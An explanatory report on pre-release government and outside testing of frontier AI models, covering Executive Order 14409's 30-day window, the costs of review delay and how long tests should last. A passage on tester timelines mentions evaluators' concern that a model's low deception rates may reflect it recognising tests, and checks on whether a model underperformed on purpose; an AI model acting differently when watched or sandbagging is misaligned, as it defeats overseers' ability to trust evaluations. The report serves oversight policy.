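# Review delay in AI oversight: what it costs, how it can be misused and how to limit it

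## How AI models are checked before release and what a review hold is

In a pre-deployment review, a government body or outside tester checks an AI model before its developer releases it. Reviewers look mostly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The US government signed its first agreements for such testing in 2024. Since then, leading models have begun to overtake one another every few weeks, and the time a review takes now matters commercially as well as for safety.

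A developer might have a model ready to release on 1 March but agree to a reviewer's request to wait 30 days. On 12 March, a rival releases a slightly better model. By the time the first model comes out on 31 March, some of the customers who wanted the best model available have gone elsewhere. When the developer agreed to wait, nobody could tell whether the reviewer would find nothing wrong or would find, on day 20, a way to make the model write working attacks on hospital networks, which would make the delay well worth it.

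The developer in this example is under a review hold, a period in which it may not release a product, or must withdraw it, because a check is unfinished. An access window is the period before release in which an outside tester can use a model, and it does not necessarily delay the release. The net delay is the number of days a review postpones release beyond the date the developer would otherwise have been ready. If the developer had given the reviewer access on 1 February, while its own engineers were still testing, the 30 days would have ended on 3 March and the net delay would have been two days instead of 30. However, the reviewer would have spent February on an unfinished model.

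### From the end of training to general release

Training does not stop at one clean moment. After the long computing run that gives a model most of its knowledge, developers go on shaping its behaviour and adding safeguards, often until shortly before launch. The stages after that run look roughly like this:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer's staff | The developer's own safety and security teams |
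| Outside testing | Invited testers as well | Contracted evaluators, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Partner release | A limited group of chosen organisations | The developer, with reports from the partners |
| General release | Any customer | The developer; government testers may continue |

Stages can overlap, and a developer may skip the partner release. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a limited group first and to everyone later. Some models are available only to the limited group at launch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

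The developer is the first to check a model. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a two-page accord with President Trump on how to do these checks. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to monitor a model's capabilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Such an auditor examines a company's controls and can do so year-round without delaying any particular launch.

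Developers also contract outside evaluators to test individual new models in the weeks before release. A weakness of this arrangement is that the evaluator depends on the developer for access and often for income. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), prefers federally funded research centres as assessors partly because they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

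The main US government tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's page now lists its official name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump told agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 obtained access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, under agreements NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

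On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure everything the model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements continue on updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST's announcement mentions no time limit for tests and no power for CAISI to stop a release.

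Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In late 2024 the two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI's records from the time. When institutes test jointly, the developer waits only once. By September 2026 the White House wanted US testing to come first. It had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British until US authorities had tested them, and a senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

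A developer that wants both reviews under such a policy must run them one after the other, so two 30-day windows would take 60 days. More likely, the British test gets shorter or moves to after the launch. UK AISI's exclusion has not been permanent, however. It reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026.

### Four kinds of hold

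A developer whose finished model is not on sale may be in any of four positions, which differ mainly in who can end the wait.

Voluntary waiting is the mildest form of hold. The developer postpones release because its own tests, or tests it commissioned, are unfinished or have raised a concern. This kind of hold is easy to adopt but a weak safeguard, because the developer alone decides and can end it at any time, for example the day after a rival launches.

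In a requested wait, a government asks a developer to wait, and the developer can legally refuse. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

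A company's freedom to refuse is doubtful. That same month the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models as other developers had, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The government had also just shown what it could do to a model already on the market, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects companies' compliance. Developers may have their own reasons to agree, such as closer work with defence and civilian agencies on security, but it is hard to treat a request as purely voluntary when the government making it also holds a legal power.

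Medicines face a legal bar before release, meaning that a company cannot sell them until the regulator approves. In the United States, such a bar exists for AI models only as a proposal. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A mandatory evaluation is a bar only if the law also forbids release until the evaluator is satisfied, and drafters can easily confuse the two.

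A forced withdrawal happens after launch. In June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The directive came three days after Fable 5's launch, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. A withdrawal probably does more commercial damage per day than a wait before launch, because customers have already started to build on the product and must find a substitute, most likely a rival's.

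### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which covers model release, directs officials to set up a voluntary framework through which developers can show certain models to the government early, and a test for deciding which models qualify.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead work on a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities", and on the threshold a model must pass to be a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Because the process is classified, developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered and have to ask. The framework is meant to include a channel for this.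 The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), advised developers to consider asking soon after the benchmarking process was complete, since the government may never disclose the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and its application, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using the federally funded research centres, which would add a step to every review. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. Those are good reasons to think the centres could start quickly, but not much evidence about when they would finish.

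Developers of covered models would be able to give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they plan to share the models with "other trusted partners". As written, the text provides for government access but no power to hold a model back. A developer that opens its model 30 days before a date it had already set loses no time. The text doesn't require government approval, and it has no rule for tests that are still unfinished after 30 days.

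The planned date is when the model goes to trusted partners, which happens before the public launch. These partners are organisations that get early access chiefly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The day after the signing, Latham & Watkins pointed out that the government's window comes before this partner stage. Reporters have often missed this. Forlini, for example, places the 30 days before public release.

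The public may get a model long after the government does. Suppose a developer opens a model to the government on 1 March and to partners on 31 March, then releases it to the public six weeks later, on 12 May. The public gets it 72 days after the government did. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so anyone who compares "a 30-day review" with a developer's lead over its rivals may be measuring the wrong interval. Not all of those 72 days are net delay, since some developers would run a partner stage anyway.

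Under the order, developers and the government are to "collaborate" on choosing the partners, but in practice the government may have the final say. Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now require government approval, according to a CNBC report summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. If the sources are right, officials can slow a release by taking a long time to approve the list, and the 30-day limit does not cover that delay.

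Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials may create under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The export-control directive against Anthropic rested on such powers and came ten days after the order, as RUSI noted. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose 30 days stretched to 45 would have no claim under it.

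### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework, due by 1 August, was to set out the working details. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December.

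Public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, which the public cannot download, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither of those terms has a clear definition. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, but no single office would be in charge, so it is unclear whom a developer should contact when the 30 days end.

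Officials reportedly also encouraged companies to submit models as close to the public version as possible. This makes the test more accurate, but it also makes net delay more likely, because a nearly final model exists only near the end of development, when the developer has little work of its own left to do during the 30 days.

Because reviews are secret, a company cannot tell whether a rival's review followed the rules or whether its own model would face one. The Congressional Research Service also worries that major developers may decline to take part, or that the review may be too short to find the risks.

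### Laws that require disclosure and no approval

The best-known laws on frontier AI don't require developers to wait for approval before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a tenth of that, 10²⁵, and attaches duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, as Latham & Watkins set out. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act will require the same from 1 January 2027, but with 72 hours for the report, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines apply to the developer and start with an incident. Reviewers have no deadline because they don't have to approve anything, and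 a company that has published its framework can launch when it likes. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will have effects well beyond the state. Europe comes closest to a hold, but only after launch. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

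## Working out what a day of delay costs

A review costs a developer the net delay in days multiplied by the value the developer loses per day. The public loses a different amount, because many customers who can't get the new model buy a rival's, and the rival's gain offsets part of the developer's loss. A government that relies on a developer's estimate will therefore tend to overstate the cost to the public. It may also overlook losses to people outside the market, such as those whose hospital or bank has a software flaw that a better model would have found.

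### Finding the net delay

A review that ends before the developer is ready causes no net delay. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March for a 30-day review, and its engineers need until 26 March to finish the safeguards. The review ends on 31 March, so the net delay is five days.

The ready date (26 March here) is hard to establish because only the developer knows it, and the developer has a reason to put it early. A reviewer can ask for evidence that predates the dispute, such as the internal launch schedule or contracts for the computing capacity the launch needs. Time spent fixing a dangerous flaw should stay out of the calculation, because including it would make the most useful reviews look the most expensive.

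If one review in five overruns by 30 days, the expected net delay in the example rises from five days to 11, and the developer has to plan its launch without knowing whether its own review will overrun.

### How long a lead lasts

The value of a day depends partly on how soon a rival will catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each top-scoring model had held the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

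The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but this is misleading. Epoch AI counts a change whenever a new model scores higher, even if the same company made both. OpenAI's o1 overtook OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, and GPT-5 overtook o3-pro. Only about eight of the changes moved the lead to a different company:

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days |
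|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Still ahead in June 2026 | Over 180 |

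The median length of the seven completed leads is 72 days. This is probably the better measure of a company's loss, since a company doesn't lose customers when its own next model takes the lead. But the leads varied widely in length. A 30-day hold on Google alone would have erased both of its leads, while the same hold on OpenAI in September 2024 would have shortened the lead that followed by about 15%.

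Some of these changes are also very small. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant increases. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenAI's best score, but OpenAI released a model the same day that scored 0.3 points higher than Claude.

Which model ranks first also depends on the index. In September 2026 Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, although Fable led on software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a competing index, ranked Fable 5.1 first overall that month.

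Companies also replace their own models quickly. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after 73 days, Opus 4.7 after another 70, Opus 4.8 after another 42 and Fable 5 after another 12. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz counted about 20 releases a month from the major labs between November 2025 and August 2026, most of them minor. The top score on Artificial Analysis's index jumped by three points or more about every three and a half months, so a developer with a large improvement may have more than seven weeks to profit from it.

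### Setting the delay against the lead

The table shows how much of each period a delay uses up if only one developer waits and its rivals release on schedule.

| Net delay | Median lead of a model (49 days) | Median lead of a company (72 days) | Gap between large jumps (about 106 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 19% | 13% |
| 30 days | 61% | 42% | 28% |
| 90 days | 184% | 125% | 85% |

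A figure above 100% means the model never leads. With a typical 49-day lead and a 90-day delay, the rival's better model has been on sale for 41 days when the delayed one launches.

If every developer waits 30 days, the lead still lasts 49 days and no developer loses customers to a rival, but users get every new model a month late. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so users would always have models about 1.2 points weaker than they could have had. That is slightly more than half the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

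If the review runs alongside work that the developer must do anyway, as in the March example, the net delay is five days, or 10% of a 49-day lead. Most of the time saved comes from starting the review early, which doesn't require shortening it.

Review delays don't accumulate from one model to the next unless the review also slows development. A developer that releases a model every 70 days and waits 30 days each time still releases every 70 days, although it loses part of its lead each time if its rivals don't wait. The US framework would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. If the developer uses each model to help build the next, the review could then delay both.

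### Whether a lead brings in money

A lead on benchmarks doesn't necessarily bring in much revenue, because most customers don't use the best model. Tunguz looked at OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. About 84% of the tokens (the chunks of text that companies bill for) went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one on its list that week. But OpenRouter's data leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they may well care most about having the best model.

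Tunguz also cites spending data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11% of their spending on Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive mainline model, accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. The June withdrawal probably lowered the Fable figures. Even so, delaying a flagship seems to put only a minority of a developer's sales at risk, and some of those sales will go to the developer's own older models. The share of revenue lost is therefore likely to be far smaller than the 61% in the table, which is a share of time at the top.

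The June withdrawal, which lasted less than three weeks, also gives a rough test. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts of Anthropic's finances from before and after the withdrawal. The central forecast of annualised revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The chance of a stock market listing by 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low-end forecast of the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. When the government lifted the order, the forecaster judged that half to three-quarters of this damage had been reversed.

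This is one forecaster's model and no substitute for sales figures, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout. But nearly all of the estimated damage came from the possibility that the hold would drag on or happen again. Multiplying days by lost sales would leave out that risk. The estimate also suggests that a fixed end date is worth a lot to a developer, even if the review is no shorter.

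Customer loyalty can raise or lower the cost of delay. Tunguz expects large companies to settle on one or two suppliers and to leave a task with whichever model first does it well enough. If so, an established developer can be delayed by a month without losing many customers. But a developer that misses the month in which a bank picks its supplier may lose years of sales, so the value lost per day can be close to zero for weeks and then very high.

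### Separating the developer's loss from society's

Suppose that a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day after running costs. During a 30-day hold, the customers who wanted it use other models or go without. The developer earns $6 million a day from those who use its older models, and rivals earn $3 million from those who switch. Nobody earns the remaining $1 million. Users also lose $1 million a day in value to them because they have to make do with something worse. These figures are invented, but they show how to do the sum:

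| | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss | $4 million | $120 million |
| Rivals' gain | $3 million | $90 million |
| Users' loss | $1 million | $30 million |
| Society's loss (4 − 3 + 1) | $2 million | $60 million |

The developer can truthfully claim to have lost $120 million, twice what society lost. Each extra day of review transfers $3 million from the developer to its rivals, which gives the rivals a motive to seek a strategic hold. If the rivals are foreign and the government counts only its own residents' gains and losses, the transfer no longer cancels out and the cost rises to $150 million. None of these figures includes the harm that the review may prevent, which should be weighed against the cost.

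### Costs to defenders and gains for developers who don't wait

Some of the greatest harm from delay may fall on people who never buy the model. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic had let selected partners use that model to find and fix flaws before any public release. If this early access caused the whole increase, delaying it by 30 days would have left roughly 1,000 serious flaws unreported for another month. That is an upper estimate, since other models were improving at the same time.

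Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30 days come before the partner stage, so a net delay there would directly affect these defenders, while a hold on only the public launch would not.

A hold keeps the model from attackers as well, so defenders mainly need to know how long they have before attackers get something equally good. Attackers can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to run. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported the institute's warning that defenders therefore have less time to prepare. On these estimates, giving defenders the model 30 days later would shorten their head start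 by between a seventh and a quarter.

Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, after testing a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3. That is more reassuring, but GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

Open-weight developers gain commercially too, because the US framework reportedly covers only closed models, so they don't have to wait. Across general abilities, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was six months under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed one's. The true gap may be wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found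 that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

A 30-day hold on every closed American model uses up a quarter of a four-month lead, and a 90-day hold uses up three-quarters. Neither hold improves the followers' models, and either might slow them if the followers learn from the leaders. FutureSearch mentions press reports that Chinese labs are suspected of distillation, which means training a model on the output of another lab's model. A lab that relies on distillation has to wait for the public release.

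### How trade economists priced a day

Economists who study trade have much better data on delay than anyone has for AI. In *Time as a Trade Barrier* (2013), David Hummels and Georg Schaur used US import records from 1991 to 2005 to estimate what buyers would pay to save a day. Exporters could ship by air, which is fast and expensive, or by sea, which is cheap and can take weeks. The extra cost of air freight and the length of the sea voyage varied between routes, so Hummels and Schaur could infer the value of a day from exporters' choices. Each day in transit was equivalent to a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1% of the value of the goods, and trade in parts and components was the most sensitive to time.

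In *Trading on Time* (2010), Simeon Djankov, Caroline Freund and Cong Pham used World Bank data from 98 countries on how many days a standard cargo takes to get from the factory to the ship. Countries with slow procedures differ from fast ones in many other ways, so they compared similar exporters that sold to the same markets. Each extra day before shipping cut trade by more than 1%, about as much as if the country were 70 kilometres further from its trading partners.

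The nearest equivalent to a review hold is the customs delay studied in *Customs* (2015), by Christian Volpe Martincus, Jerónimo Carballo and Alejandro Graziano. The paper uses records of all of Uruguay's export transactions from 2002 to 2011, including how long each spent in customs. Officers may take longer over shipments that look suspicious, which would distort a simple comparison, so the study uses the element of chance in which shipments were inspected. A 10% increase in customs time reduced a firm's exports by about 4%, and sales to newer buyers fell most.

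Two of these findings probably apply to AI. Newer customers are likely to be the first to leave during a hold, and companies that build a model into their own products, as manufacturers do with components, are likely to be hurt most by waiting. The percentages are harder to use. One day is about 2% of a 49-day lead, which is close to the top of Hummels and Schaur's range, but the match is a coincidence because their figure is a share of a price and this one is a share of time. A slow port delays every shipment for as long as it stays slow, while a review delays each model once. Software doesn't rot or tie up money in a warehouse, though computing capacity reserved for a launch may stand idle. When one exporter is slow, buyers often turn to another, so the two studies of lost exports include sales that moved to other exporters, and their estimates are closer to a developer's loss than to society's.

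Hummels and Schaur's method may be more useful than their numbers, since AI customers also choose between a better, more expensive product and a cheaper one. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output, twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to FutureSearch. It scored 2.7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index, which is about 71 days of progress at the recent rate. Customers who paid double paid about an extra 1.4% of the older model's price for each day of progress. This estimate is very rough, because the margins of error on the two scores overlap. It also applies only to the customers behind 6% of the tokens in Ramp's data, since the rest evidently didn't think ten weeks of progress was worth the extra money.

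## Choosing how long a review should last

The best length for a review depends on how much is lost with each day of delay and how much danger testers remove in a day. Nobody has measured the danger removed, but developers and evaluators have published how long some tests lasted and, in a few cases, what the testers had to leave out.

### How much time testers have had

When developers release a major model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing times given in these cards and in evaluators' own reports up to April 2026. An AI model did much of the searching and miclchen only spot-checked the results, so the list may contain errors. Of the evaluators in the table, METR tests how well models can work on their own, Apollo Research looks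 for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
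| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers never say how long outside testers had, so these cases may not be typical. Some earlier tests ran longer. OpenAI's testers worked on versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024.

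Testers may not spend every day of access testing. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. That was four weeks from first access to launch, with three weeks of testing and six days for OpenAI to act on the results. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days in its system card, while METR reported three weeks. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran over the Easter weekend and covered two versions of the model.

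A rule that promises testers "seven days' access" could mean very little. It should also specify which version they get, whether weekends count, and how long before launch they must report.

### What testers can't do in a week

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and try known attacks, which often reveals only the obvious problems. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

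Much of the time goes into building a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. With a poor scaffold, a model that could break into a network may fail to do so, and the testers may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Testers also need time to repeat each task. If a model succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the margin of error on its success rate is about 22 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 80 attempts in total.

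The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods. No test in the table lasted that long. METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks, about three-quarters of the 20 days, and UK AISI tested Opus 4.6 for three working days, or 15%.

Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of a short review window preventing a test. Anthropic gave Apollo Research one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. It had previously warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested, which standard tests are poor at ruling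 out. Apollo's decision was probably more useful than a rushed assessment that found no problems, which readers could have mistaken for evidence of safety.

Better information can make up for some lost review time. During the GPT-5 review, METR used AI to go through the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

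In a window as long as 20 business days, the developer may change the model so much that the testers' results no longer describe the version it launches. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even accurate findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend continuous monitoring alongside occasional deep reviews.

Charnock and colleagues also assume that the number of testers stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. But there may not be enough experts to provide those hours. METR already measures some models late and skips others because of its limited capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the same few people test every model, doubling the time they spend on each would halve the number they can test.

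### How the US window went from 90 days to 30

The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 were a political compromise. On 20 May 2026, Axios reported that a draft of the order asked developers to share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. The draft that Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* later printed in full set the period at "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners.

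Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He had just spoken with his adviser David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

AI companies and Sacks had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry, according to sources cited in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Sacks also feared that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. Another worry was that sharing a model with Washington for 90 days might stop companies from sharing it with allied governments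 that wanted to run their own tests. The shorter window didn't settle this issue, which Conner (2026) still listed as unresolved in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

Executives at several of the largest AI companies, however, told the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that it couldn't put off an order forever. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, urged Trump to sign it and called for more oversight. Some people in the negotiations wanted to make the review mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped revive the order, and Trump approved it on 1 June after concluding that enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

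Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Sacks called the change a "game changer" because developers could now comply "without delaying new model releases". That is true only for developers that have a nearly finished model a month before launch. Ninety days would have been much harder to fit in. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so it would have had to hand over Opus 4.6 before releasing Opus 4.5 to give the government 90 days without delaying the launch.

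The lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable difference between the draft and the signed order, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. BGR's Sean Cooksey concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the EU Code's 20 business days, while 14 days contain 10. The similarity between the 30-day and EU figures is probably a coincidence, since the accounts of the negotiation include no estimate of how long the tests take. The EU figure is a minimum for the tester, while the signed order sets a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would comply with the order.

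John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked Insurance Journal what the government proposed to do with 30 days of early access to a model. Officials have no good basis for choosing between 14 days and 90 until they know which tests they want to run.

### A formula for the best length

A simple formula relates the cost of delay to the quality of testing. The figures here are illustrative. Let *T* be the number of days of review and *c* the cost of each day's delay. Let *H* be the harm a serious flaw would cause if the model launched with it, and *p* the chance that the model has such a flaw when the review starts. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which testers find and fix flaws. With λ = 0.1, they remove roughly 10% of the remaining danger each day.

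The aim is to choose the *T* that makes the total expected cost as small as possible:

*cT* + *Hp*·exp(−λ*T*)

The cost of delay, *cT*, rises by the same amount every day. The expected harm, *Hp*·exp(−λ*T*), falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because less danger is left to find. Testing should go on until one more day would remove only as much expected harm as it costs, which happens when λ*Hp*·exp(−λ*T*) = *c*. Solving for *T* gives the best length:

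*T* = ln(λ*pH*/*c*)/λ

If this is negative, the best length is zero.

Suppose a delay costs $20 million a day and there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw that could cause $20 billion in harm. The expected harm before testing is $1 billion. With λ = 0.1, the first day of testing removes nearly $100 million of it, far more than the day costs, and the best review length is 16 days. With λ = 0.02, the first day removes only about $20 million, which at most covers that day's cost, and later days remove less, so the best length is zero.

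| Length of review | Total expected cost, λ = 0.1 | Total expected cost, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 14 days | $527 million | $1,036 million |
| 16 days | $522 million | $1,046 million |
| 30 days | $650 million | $1,149 million |
| 90 days | $1,800 million | $1,965 million |

With the better tests, reviews of 14 and 16 days are almost equally good, and a 30-day review is still much better than none, but a 90-day review is worse than none. These results depend heavily on the daily cost of delay. At $2 million a day, the best length rises to 39 days with the better tests and 115 days with the weaker ones. A reviewer that treats the developer's loss as society's loss will therefore end the review too early.

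When tests are weak, the best review length can be zero. Slow testers need more time to reach a given level of safety, but each day of delay still costs $20 million and adds little safety. At that cost, the best length is never more than about 18 days, however good or bad the tests are. A government with poor tests would do better to improve them than to ask for a longer window. It should still test on any days that don't delay the launch, because *c* is zero on those days and even weak testing is worth doing.

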